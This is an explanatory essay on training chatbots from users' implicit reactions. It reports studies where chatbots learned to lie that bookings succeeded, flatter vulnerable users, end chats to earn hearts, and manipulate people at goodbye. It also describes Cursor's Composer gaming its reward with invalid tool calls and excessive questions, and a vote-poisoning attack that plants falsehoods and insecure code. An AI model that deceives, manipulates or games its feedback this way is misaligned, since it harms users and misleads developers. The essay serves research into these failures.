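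The first of the researchers' two main safeguards was to mix standard safety data into every round of training. Even when this made up as much as 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The second safeguard was a separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, that removed harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from learning to lie that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the obvious cases, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

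Tests for sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original. The chatbot's written reasoning didn't reliably reveal the problem either, because it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

The same problems appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. All of these models are now old, but the researchers expected better training methods to make gaming more effective, because the problems come from the feedback rather than the model.

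### From simulated ratings to real reactions

The users in these experiments were simulated, and although they could end a conversation early, the reward came from their explicit ratings. Williams and colleagues designed the settings to make gaming possible, so the results show that gaming can happen but not how common it is.

The booking result should also hold for implicit reactions. Someone who believes that their flight is booked has no reason to frown, complain or rephrase the request, so the lie improves every immediate reaction. Implicit reactions are noisier than ratings, so a system might need more data to learn the lie, but that is little protection if a company has millions of conversations to train it on.

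Implicit reactions have one advantage over ratings here, because they can come after the user discovers the lie. A thumbs-up stays in the record after the traveller finds out at the airport that there is no ticket. But the traveller may then send an angry message, which would expose the lie if the company linked it to the earlier conversation.

Simulated users may also be easier to please than real ones. In *PRISM-X* (2026), simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while real users were less sycophantic than the models. Evidence from real people is therefore more useful, although most of it concerns deliberate feedback.

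In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. They call the heart an implicit signal, though it is closer to a thumbs-up. Users attached one to about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined its predictions, at different weights, with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned real users to one of three versions.

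| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

People often send a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Training therefore pushed the chatbot to end conversations. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and the version with the higher weight sometimes answered message after message with another goodbye. Its average helpfulness score fell by 16%.

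Rewarding continued conversation had the opposite effect on Chai, and it seemed to make BlenderBot produce more controversial messages. In each case the system shifted towards whatever behaviour accompanied the signal, whether or not that behaviour helped anyone.

Evidence also suggests that real users sometimes approve of replies that may be bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over value judgements or personal decisions. In one pattern, users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to exchanges with moderate or severe potential for such harm.

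Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, and some of these users may have been happy to defer. But the result suggests that gameable users like those in the 2024 simulations also exist in real life.

A model can also come to behave worse when its users reward good behavior. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, used self-distillation to train Qwen3-14B repeatedly on its own answers to 20 harmful requests. A simulated user praised the model's early refusals. On a separate test, the share of harmful requests the model complied with still rose from 31% to as much as 64%.

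The model didn't fool anyone or win more approval by complying, so this was not feedback gaming. The phrase "I like Owls" caused a similar decline when the researchers used it in place of the user's feedback, so the meaning of the praise can't explain the result. The result points to a separate risk in the self-distillation method that Kleine Buening and colleagues used to learn from users' messages. Training on specially selected harmless requests caused the problem, but training on a random set of harmless requests didn't.

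### A coding assistant that learns from its users

The company behind Cursor trains on more than dissatisfied follow-ups. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the process in March 2026. Composer is the company's own model for writing and editing code, and Cursor trains it in a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions.
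2. Software turns users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its own tests and releases it if there is no significant decline.

Because the cycle is short, almost all the feedback concerns the version in training. Feedback on an older version could push the model to correct faults it no longer has.

In a randomised comparison for Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no margins of error. The first two measures closely resemble the reactions that Composer trains on. They would improve if the code got better or if users noticed fewer of its faults.

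Cursor reports two ways in which Composer learned to avoid bad rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands a model sends to other software to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid command, so Composer learned to send one when it was likely to fail a task, and the failure never counted. Each recorded failure probably made a genuine attempt less likely, while invalid commands went unpunished and so became more likely by comparison. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

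In the second case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward included no incentive to stop asking and start editing. Composer's editing rate fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

Neither trick depended on deceiving the user. The broken commands kept failures out of the training data, so the frown formula needs a fifth factor, the chance that the system records a reaction. The questions reduced mistakes because a model can't break code it doesn't edit, which looks like improvement if one counts only mistakes. A developer therefore has to measure how much useful work the model does as well as how often it goes wrong.

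### Faults that users cannot see

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated task gets a higher score, but a person who needs working code will object. They therefore see each attempt to cheat as a bug report that helps the company improve the training. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

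The argument is plausible for faults that get in the user's way. Users will soon complain about a program that crashes, and they may lose patience if they keep getting questions instead of edits. But Cursor says it found the decline in editing through monitoring. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) likewise describes staff watching for odd habits, such as long passages of reasoning in code comments, and adding rewards to correct them.

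Security flaws are a harder test, because insecure code can work normally until someone attacks it. If the user keeps a flawed edit, a system that rewards lasting edits will count it as a success.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, looked for such problems in about 302,600 code changes with a visible sign of AI authorship. They ran automatic checks on the code before and after each change, then checked whether each new problem remained in the latest version of the project. About 23% did, and the share was similar for problems more than nine months old. The AI tools introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed, but removed slightly more untidy or hard-to-maintain code than they added.

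Some of the surviving problems were trivial, and developers may have seen others and decided to leave them. The study had no comparison group of changes written by people. But it shows that a correction can come late. In one project, an undefined variable that would crash the program stayed in the code for 42 days, while Cursor usually receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

A comparison with human programmers is more favourable to AI. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined proposed code changes from five AI agents and from people working on public projects. Developers reversed 11.4% of the accepted changes from Cursor within 90 days, compared with 11.5% of those from people. The other agents' rates ranged from 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex to 14.5% for Devin. Only 2.9% of the agents' changes contained a suspicious security pattern, compared with 4.6% of people's.

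These figures are evidence against the idea that AI code is full of hidden faults, but they don't show whether training on reactions increases such faults. The changes date from December 2024 to July 2025, before Cursor described its five-hour cycle. Reversals are also a visible reaction, so they don't capture flaws that nobody has found. A better test would compare versions of Composer with and without this training and have security specialists inspect the code. Cursor's post doesn't include this comparison.

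Complaints may also fall because users are checking less, even if the model stays the same. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that developers review a falling share of the changes that agents make. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that faults introduced by AI last longer when the review is shallow. The model's developer could mistake the drop in complaints for progress.

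### Companion apps at goodbye

Chatbots that act as friends or partners can influence whether a person leaves. Researchers audited six popular companion apps by having a language model play the user for four exchanges and then send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 1,200 replies, 200 from each app.

Two people independently checked the replies for emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

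| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The share was 37% across the first five apps, or 31% if Flourish, a wellness app, is included. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed that the chatbot would suffer if the user left, or described it grabbing the user's arm.

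The researchers then ran four experiments with 3,300 adults in the United States to test whether such replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye. The chatbot answered with a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and people could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

After the polite farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four tactics also prolonged the conversation, though by less.

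Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger helped explain why people wrote more after the manipulative replies in general. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite to the chatbot. A system that counts each further message as a success, even "you can't stop me", would learn to send manipulative replies again.

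In the final experiment, manipulative farewells made people more likely to say they would stop using the app and criticise it to others. Different measures of disapproval can therefore give opposite results for the same reply.

The audit doesn't show that the apps learned these tactics from data on how long users stay. The companies may have written clingy characters on purpose, or the models may have picked up the behaviour from fiction and role-play. Of the five apps that gave any manipulative replies, Chai had the lowest rate, even though its developers had published experiments on training chatbots to keep users talking. This is weak evidence either way, since Chai's models may have changed between those experiments and the audit. To test whether training was responsible, a company would have to compare the same model's farewells before and after it was trained on retention data.

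### Waiting for the outcome

One remedy is to collect the reaction later, when the person knows how things turned out. *RLHS* (2025) proposes a version of this for chatbots that advise people on decisions. An evaluator, either a person or another language model, judges the advice only after seeing a simulation of what happened next. A chatbot would gain less by being overly optimistic, because the evaluator would also see the disappointment that followed.

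It matters whether the later reaction replaces the first one or merely adds to it. Suppose an honest report of a failed booking earns −1, while a lie earns +1 at once and a penalty of $D$ if a later complaint reaches the training data. If that happens with probability $q$, honesty earns more only when

$$-1 > 1 - qD, \quad \text{or} \quad qD > 2$$

If half of the deceived travellers' complaints reach the training data, the later penalty has to be more than four times as large as the immediate one for training to favour honesty. Leaving the immediate reaction out of training removes the bonus for lying, so even a small later penalty would be enough.

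Some evidence suggests that people's later reactions can differ from their immediate ones. On Chai, the reward model that lengthened conversations most did least to bring people back after thirty days. The farewell experiments also found a gap between how long people stayed and whether they wanted to keep using the app. But neither result shows that training on later reactions makes a chatbot better for people, and someone may return every day because they have become dependent on it.

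Later reactions are also harder to learn from. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention can be difficult to predict from individual replies, because many other things affect whether a person comes back. Simulating outcomes avoids the wait, but the evaluator won't see any harm that the simulation leaves out. Some faults, such as an undiscovered security flaw, may never produce a reaction.

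### Penalising influence

A second remedy is to subtract a penalty for influencing the user, so that training maximises $F - \lambda I$, where $F$ is the feedback, $I$ is a measure of the influence and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Defining $I$ is difficult because nearly all useful advice changes what people think or do. For example, a chatbot influences someone whether it persuades them to stop smoking or to start. Williams and colleagues note that researchers have proposed several ways to remove the incentive to influence people, but doubt that any is sufficient without unrealistic assumptions.

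Developers can penalise a reply for looking harmful more easily than for harming the user. The 2024 experiments included such a penalty, in which conversations the filter rejected became negative examples instead of being discarded. It didn't clearly outperform the other filters. A penalty works only on behaviour that the judge recognises, so it can favour manipulation that is harder to spot.

Limiting the weight on reactions is cruder, but some evidence from real users supports it. At the lower of Meta's two weights, the chatbot still received more hearts, its helpfulness score fell by only 4%, and the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes. But the chatbot still said "bye" almost three times as often as before, so the lower weight reduced the gaming without removing it. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only for replies that already score well on helpfulness, but leave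 that to future work.

### Using reactions only to find problems

The third remedy is to keep reactions out of training and use them to diagnose faults. Cursor does this with its agent harness, the prompts, tools and other software around the model. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes how the company compares versions of the harness on real users. Cursor tracks how much of the agent's code users keep after fixed periods, and has a language model read users' replies for signs of satisfaction. If a user pastes in an error report, for instance, the agent probably failed. In one test, a more expensive model for summarising past work made almost no difference to quality, so Cursor dropped the idea.

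Meta's results suggest that reactions are more trustworthy when no system is trained on them. The reward model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with changes in the hearts that ten versions of the chatbot received. None of those versions had been trained directly on hearts, so their training had not specifically rewarded exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Han and colleagues recommend using the reward model's score to help decide which versions to release, together with separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They say the score by itself mainly measures a positive tone.

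Using reactions for diagnosis weakens the pressure towards gaming but doesn't eliminate it. If a company tests fifty versions and always releases the one with the fewest complaints, it may still choose the version whose faults are hardest to notice. The pressure is much lower than in training, where reactions adjust every weight in the model, but it builds up over many releases.

Companies can guard against this by checking some of the work directly. In the cover-letter example, the chatbot that makes half as many faults and the chatbot whose users notice half as many faults both draw about 72 frowns per 1,000 letters. Someone who knew the applicants' histories and checked 100 random letters from each would expect to find about 20 faulty letters from the first and 40 from the second. For code, the checker would need the skill to find security flaws that users had missed. Direct checking costs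 far more per case than counting complaints, but a company needs to check only a sample.

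## Whose reactions count, and can people misuse them?

A system that learns from people's reactions gives the most influence to those who react most. They aren't a random sample of the people it serves, and some of them may be trying to teach it something false or harmful. Explicit ratings have the same problems, but people can skip a rating more easily than they can suppress a frown.

### Who objects

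According to the review by Douglas and colleagues, people who confront others for breaking norms tend to be outgoing, altruistic, sensitive to injustice and good at managing their emotions, and they tend to believe that people can change. People are more likely to speak up when a violation affects them personally or makes them angry, and less likely when other bystanders are present. Those with more power are often more willing to object, while those with less face the worst backlash. For example, people judge women who call out sexist comments less favourably than men who do so.

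Culture affects how often people object and how they do it. People sanction more in cultures with little tolerance for norm violations. The review also cites evidence that people in collectivist cultures find direct confrontation more appropriate, while those in individualist cultures find gossip more appropriate. Gossip doesn't show up in a chatbot's records, so two equally unhappy groups could leave very different numbers of complaints. Cultural differences in facial expression would add to the imbalance in systems with cameras.

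These findings concern people's reactions to other people, and some may not carry over to chatbots, whose users have little backlash to fear. A household robot is closer to the situations in the review, because several people may see the same mistake. If everyone else relies on the most powerful person in the room to object, the robot will mainly learn what that person minds.

### Counting people instead of complaints

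Suppose a chatbot gives each of its 100 users equal numbers of brief and detailed answers. Ten users complain nine times each, always about detailed answers. The other 90 users complain once each, 60 about a brief answer and 30 about a detailed one, so the first ten users produce half of the complaints.

| | Against detailed answers | Against brief answers |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints from the ten frequent complainers | 90 | 0 |
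| Complaints from the other 90 users | 30 | 60 |
| Total, counting every complaint | 120 | 60 |
| Total, counting every person once | 40 | 60 |

A system that counts complaints would learn to give brief answers, although 60 of the 100 users dislike them. To count people instead, a developer can divide each complaint by the number of complaints its author made. The total against a style of answer $s$ is then

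$$W_s = \sum_u \frac{n_{u,s}}{n_u}$$

where $n_{u,s}$ is the number of complaints that user $u$ made about that style and $n_u$ is the number they made altogether. With these weights, the system would learn to give detailed answers.

Weighting by person ignores how much people mind. The ten frequent complainers might be blind users whose software reads every answer aloud. Long answers would then inconvenience them far more than short ones would inconvenience anyone else. The best solution would be to give those ten users brief answers and most of the others detailed ones. That isn't possible when one behaviour has to suit everybody, as with a robot in a shared kitchen.

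Counting people also leaves out those who never complain. If the chatbot had another 100 users who all kept quiet, and 80 of them disliked detailed answers, 120 of the 200 users would prefer brief ones, but the weighted complaints would still favour detailed ones. A developer could survey users to find out how often each group complains when it is unhappy. If one group complained about 5% of the answers it disliked and another about 50%, the developer could give each complaint from the quieter group ten times the weight. But the result would then depend heavily on a few complaints, and the survey would be a form of explicit rating.

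### Filtering out trolls

Some people give misleading feedback on purpose. In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay taught it to post abuse. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested ways to filter out such users, whom they call trolls.

In one experiment, a small classifier learned to tell safe messages from unsafe ones using 200 real messages. Simulated users labelled the messages, about ten each. When every user labelled honestly, the classifier's error rate was 4%. When half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, it rose to 31%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

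To find labels that didn't fit the rest of the data, the researchers split the messages into batches and predicted each batch's labels with a model trained on the other batches. A filter could then remove single messages whose labels differed from the prediction, all messages from users whose labels differed too often, or both.

A user's overall record can reveal much more than a single label. Suppose the model disagrees with honest users on 20% of their messages and with trolls on 70%. One disagreement is weak evidence that a user is a troll, but fewer than one honest user in 1,000 would disagree with the model on at least seven of ten messages, compared with about two trolls in three.

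The table shows the classifier's error rate for ordinary trolls and for "gaslight" trolls, who supply only subtly unsafe messages and label them all safe.

| What the filter removed | Ordinary trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious messages | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Suspicious users and messages | 12% | 28% |
| All the troll data, with perfect knowledge | 8% | 5% |

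Removing whole users was less effective than removing messages, because even trolls label some messages correctly and the classifier had little data to spare. Doing both worked best against ordinary trolls. Against gaslight trolls, all three filters made the results worse. Ju and colleagues suspect this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the model could not learn that the labels were wrong.

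The classifier was small and is now old. A current language model can recognise a lot of subtle abuse, so it could check many of these labels without first learning from the trolls' data. This check would help less with local or new norms, which are the ones a system most needs to learn from reactions.

The researchers also looked at conversations between the public and Meta's BlenderBot 3. Paid reviewers judged 31% of the users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. Taking a user's other messages into account again helped identify the bad ones.

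Filters like these can also exclude honest minorities, because they treat disagreement with other users as a sign of bad faith. A small community with its own norms could lose all influence, while bad norms that most users share would pass through. The 2022 experiments couldn't reveal this problem because they assumed that every message had one correct label.

### Planting falsehoods through votes

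In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker with an ordinary user account could teach a model something specific. The attacker can write prompts and vote replies up or down, but can't write the replies or edit the training data. They prompt the model so that it sometimes gives a false or unsafe answer, then upvote that answer when it appears. Training on those votes can then make the model more likely to give that answer to other users.

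In the main experiments, the researchers used KTO to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 examples, 200 of which came from the attacker. They then asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal. It chose the false one up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before the attack. For made-up financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%.

The attack was much less effective when the model answered in its own words. At this scale, its answers about the animal and the news returned to what they had been before the attack. In a preliminary test where the attacker supplied half of 10,000 examples, the model gave the planted kind of answer only 16% of the time.

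Insecure code was easier to plant. After an attack with 200 examples, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its free-form answers to coding problems. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it contradict what it has learned. This attack is worrying because honest users often don't notice security flaws and so might not vote against the insecure code.

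The model's scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would probably miss the attack. Honest feedback also did little to weaken it. With 100 of the attacker's examples among about 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The researchers explain that the attacker's votes all push the model in one direction, while honest votes mostly concern other subjects and don't counter them. A company with millions of users may therefore be less protected by its size than it expects.

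Counting people instead of votes would help against a single attacker. If the 1,800 honest votes came from 1,800 people, the attacker's 200 votes would together count as one. But the attacker could get around this by opening 200 accounts.

These results come from small models, and commercial systems may have safeguards that the researchers couldn't test. The effect on the multiple-choice questions was also much smaller when they trained with DPO. The study shows that votes can change what a model claims and does as well as its style, but it doesn't show how easily someone could do this to a leading chatbot today.

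### Faked frowns and staged complaints

Those experiments used labels and votes, and there seems to be little direct evidence about people faking reactions. Faked reactions are probably harder to detect when they contain little that a developer can check.

A false rating takes one click, and a program can produce thousands. Each one contains almost nothing to check, so a developer can detect them only by looking for patterns, such as many new accounts voting for the same odd claim.

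A staged complaint is easier to expose if it makes a factual claim. If someone complains that a cover letter left out the hospital paragraph, another language model can look for the paragraph. It can't check "this sounds cold", which is a matter of taste. Attackers can also use language models to write any number of different, plausible complaints. A staged complaint could do more damage than a false vote, which can only favor an answer the model has already produced. Some training methods learn from a complaint's wording, so a false correction could teach the model a new falsehood.

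Frowns are hard to fake in large numbers unless the attacker can feed the software recorded or generated video, because otherwise a person has to frown at a camera each time. A single faked frown may be very hard to catch, and it might even register more strongly than a real one, since software reads posed faces more easily than spontaneous ones. A deliberate frown isn't necessarily dishonest, because people often use their faces to get others to change course. It is dishonest only if the person doesn't really mind, and the video may not show that.

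False approval may be hardest to detect when the person simply doesn't object. Someone who provokes a chatbot into an offensive reply and then chats on happily leaves much the same record as a satisfied user. A system that treats the lack of a complaint as approval would have the same problem as the classifier that learned from gaslight trolls. The users who praised chatbots for jailbroken answers caused a similar problem, though they may only have wanted the answers.

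Developers could compare several reactions from the same person. Someone who calls an answer useless and then copies all of it into a document is probably not a reliable critic. An attacker would then have to fake all the reactions consistently, which takes more work. But honest people are inconsistent too, so a strict test would exclude some of them.

### Reactions that people can't withhold

Implicit reactions are attractive as training data because people produce them without being asked, which is also the main objection to collecting them. Someone who doesn't want to help train a chatbot can ignore the thumbs-down button. But the nurse who was unhappy with her cover letter would have found it much harder to keep her face still, and she couldn't have gotten a better letter without explaining what was wrong with the first.

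Asking people for consent can change how they react, as it may have done with the museum visitors who trained Mario agents. People who know exactly what a camera is for may exaggerate or hide their reactions, so the most natural data tends to come from people who know the least about how it will be used, like the watchers in Cui and colleagues' bus experiment.

The European Union's AI Act restricts some emotion recognition, which it defines as using AI to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm. The table gives the dates as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

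| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that emotion recognition is in use | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems, which include all emotion recognition that the Act allows | 2 December 2027 |

The amendment postponed the high-risk requirements from August 2026 but didn't change the other two dates. Most systems already on the market in December 2027 will have to meet the requirements only if their design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether continual training on users' reactions would count as a significant change.

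In its February 2025 guidelines on the ban, the European Commission says that detecting a frown is not emotion recognition, but concluding from it that someone is unhappy or angry is. A robot that treats its owner's scowl as a sign of displeasure would therefore almost certainly count. A network like the one Cui and colleagues built is a less clear case, because it goes straight from facial movements to a reward without naming an emotion. But the Commission wants "emotions" to be read broadly, and says that developers can't avoid the ban by calling emotions attitudes.

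The ban depends on where people are and what role they have. A call centre may not track its employees' anger, but the ban doesn't stop it from tracking its customers'. A language-learning app may read the emotions of people who chose to use it, but not those of students whose school requires it. Selling nurseries a robot tutor that adapts to children's moods, like the one in Goren Gordon's study, would probably break the law. The medical exception doesn't cover general well-being, so the ban would probably also rule out a workplace coach that adapts to employees' facial expressions.

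The ban doesn't apply to emotions a system infers from written text, so the law protects the nurse's scowl more than her typed complaint, although the complaint reveals more about what she thinks. General data protection law applies to both if the company can link them to her.

Where emotion recognition is legal, the AI Act requires notice but doesn't itself require consent. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the notice doesn't have to state the purpose. A company could tell people that it is reading their emotions without saying in that notice that it will train a model on them. The duty to give notice also covers recordings that a company analyses later, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) give the example of a message, shown before a computer game, telling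 players that the game will record their faces to capture their emotions. They add that such a notice doesn't make the practice lawful by itself, and that data protection law may require further information.

The duty to give notice applies to those who use the system professionally. The Act would therefore not require a family to tell a visitor that their home robot reads the visitor's face, though the manufacturer might have to if it analysed the recordings. Enforcement has also been slow. A year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action over the Act's prohibited practices.

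Whether companies can train on typed reactions depends largely on their own terms. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both allowed training on consumers' chats unless the user opted out, and neither trained on business customers' chats by default. The opt-out covers whole conversations, so users can't share their requests while withholding their irritation. When privacy-conscious users opt out, their complaints are excluded too, so the model learns less about what they dislike.

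## Do implicit reactions add anything beyond explicit ratings?

Cameras and mouse logs intrude on people more than a thumbs-down button does, so developers need a good reason to use them. A reaction that tends to accompany displeasure doesn't justify the intrusion if it adds little new information. If the nurse had pressed thumbs-down under her cover letter, her frown a second earlier would have added little to that rating. The frown might have been redundant even without the rating if a language model could tell from the text that the letter left out something she needed.

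A reaction adds something if it improves a prediction of what the person wants when the predictor already has the text and any ratings. Let $Y$ be what the person wants, such as which of two replies they prefer. Let $X$ be the text, $E$ any explicit rating and $R$ the reaction. The average improvement is

$$I(Y;R \mid X,E) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(Y \mid X,E,R)}{P(Y \mid X,E)}\right]$$

The fraction compares the probability of the right answer with and without the reaction. The average is zero if the reaction adds nothing to the explicit rating, however closely the reaction tracks displeasure. The average can't be negative if the probabilities are correct, but a model that estimates them from a few hundred examples can predict less accurately when given an extra signal. Researchers therefore have to make the comparison on cases the model wasn't trained on.

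Implicit reactions could add to explicit ratings by covering replies that nobody rates, showing where a long conversation went wrong, or revealing things that people don't or can't put into a rating.

### Replies that nobody rates

Only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to an estimate from the DRIFT paper cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026). Meta's chatbot received about one heart per thousand replies. When a reply has no rating, an implicit reaction is useful if it adds information beyond the text.

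Chang and colleagues tested whether mouse and eye movements add anything beyond explicit ratings. They recruited paid workers online, who picked topics from Wikipedia and asked chatbots at least three questions about each. In about half the tasks, the worker saw two replies side by side and said which was better. The website recorded the mouse's position about ten times a second and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking. The researchers excluded workers who wrote weak summaries of their conversations, which left 59.

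They then trained models to predict the workers' choices in 695 side-by-side comparisons. Language models given only the text were right about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, without any training on the task, was right 53% of the time. A random forest, a simpler method that combines many decision trees, reached 64% using text length and features of the mouse and eye movements.

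The researchers also used each set of predictions to train eight small language models with a version of DPO. GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after this training.

| Source of the preferences | Correct predictions | Average gain in score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 55% | 0.12 |
| Eye movements | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse movements | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and eye movements | 64% | 0.19 |
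| Workers' own choices | – | 0.11 |

Adding eye movements to mouse movements made the predictions slightly more accurate but nearly halved the gain from training. Chang and colleagues suspect the model overfitted to noise in the webcam data.

The 64% figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all their data, including the comparisons on which they later tested the model. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%. The increase from 55% also reflects a change of method, since the text-only predictors were language models and the best predictor overall was a random forest. Adding the mouse and eye features to one of the language models raised its accuracy from 55% to 59%. That is a fairer measure of what the movements added, though the language model may not have used them well.

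It is also surprising that mouse movements trained the models better than the workers' own choices, since the predictor had learned from those choices. This may be partly because the predictor gives a confidence level, which the training method used to emphasise the clearest cases. The workers' choices had no confidence level, so the researchers trained on them with ordinary DPO. The comparison therefore changes both the training method and the source of the preferences. It also doesn't show that companies could do without explicit ratings, because the predictor needed them to learn what the movements meant.

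Mouse and eye movements aren't sanctions. The most useful features measured how long people spent on a reply and how far they read, and these workers tended to spend longer on replies they liked. Mouse movements were most informative for long replies, where people had to move the mouse into the text box to scroll. The predictor relied more on eye movements for short replies.

Ordinary chatbot users usually see one reply at a time, which makes prediction harder. When Chang and colleagues tried to predict the 1-to-5 score workers gave a single reply, the movements and text lengths explained only about 5% of the variation. The workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, and 27 people completed 80% of the tasks, so they may also have read differently from people with a problem to solve.

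### Finding the moment that went wrong

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, used listeners' facial expressions to divide a single rating of a whole conversation among its separate turns. Their data came from 1,656 recorded video calls between people, lasting 31 minutes on average. After each call, the participants rated how positive or negative they had felt during it.

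Lee and colleagues trained a reward model that reads the transcript and gives each turn $t$ a score $r_t$. The scores have to add up to something close to the final rating $R$. They also have to resemble $f_t$, which is 1 if software saw a positive expression on the listener's face after the turn and 0 otherwise. In simplified form, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\Big(R - \sum_{t} r_t\Big)^2 + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} (f_t - r_t)^2$$

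for a conversation of $T$ turns, where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. Suppose a conversation has four turns and a final rating of 2. The rating fits equally well if every turn scores 0.5 or if one turn scores 2 and the rest nothing. If the listener smiled only after the first and last turns, scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1 satisfy both aims exactly.

The finished reward model needs only text, so the chatbot it trains doesn't need a camera. Lee and colleagues used it to train Llama 2, then asked crowdworkers which version's replies fitted various descriptions. The table shows how often they picked each version.

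| Feedback used in training | Positive | Interesting | Would talk to again | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 24% | 28% | 80% |
| Final rating | 16% | 18% | 11% | 69% |
| Faces | 25% | 19% | 26% | 90% |
| Final rating and faces | 44% | 38% | 42% | 81% |

Training the chatbot on the final rating alone made it worse. Training it on facial expressions alone made it seem more sensible but less interesting, while training it on both made it more positive and interesting. The reward model trained only on ratings had given nearly every turn the same score, so the chatbot got little guidance from it. Adding faces made the scores vary more between turns but made predictions of the final rating very slightly worse. This is what one would expect if faces help show which turns went well but add no information about the overall rating.

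But Lee and colleagues trained each version only once, and a second run might have ranked them differently. The combined version's lead over the original Llama 2 was also much smaller on a separate set of conversations written by a language model, where workers said they would talk to the combined version again in 70% of cases, compared with 66% for the original.

The study also concerns smiles more than disapproval. A frown and a blank face both counted as zero, so the reward model couldn't learn that one was worse than the other. The listeners were reacting to other people and may have smiled out of politeness. In a separate check, people who read only the transcript predicted slightly better feelings after turns that had drawn a positive expression. The listeners' expressions therefore depended at least partly on what someone had said, though the link was weak.

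### What people leave out of a rating

The case that implicit reactions add something to ratings is strongest for corrections. A correction can specify that a chatbot should keep the hospital paragraph, which a thumbs-down can't. In the RLHI experiments, training on corrections worked slightly better in users' own conversations than a general reward model did. For facial expressions, *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences* (Candon, Chen and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a direct test.

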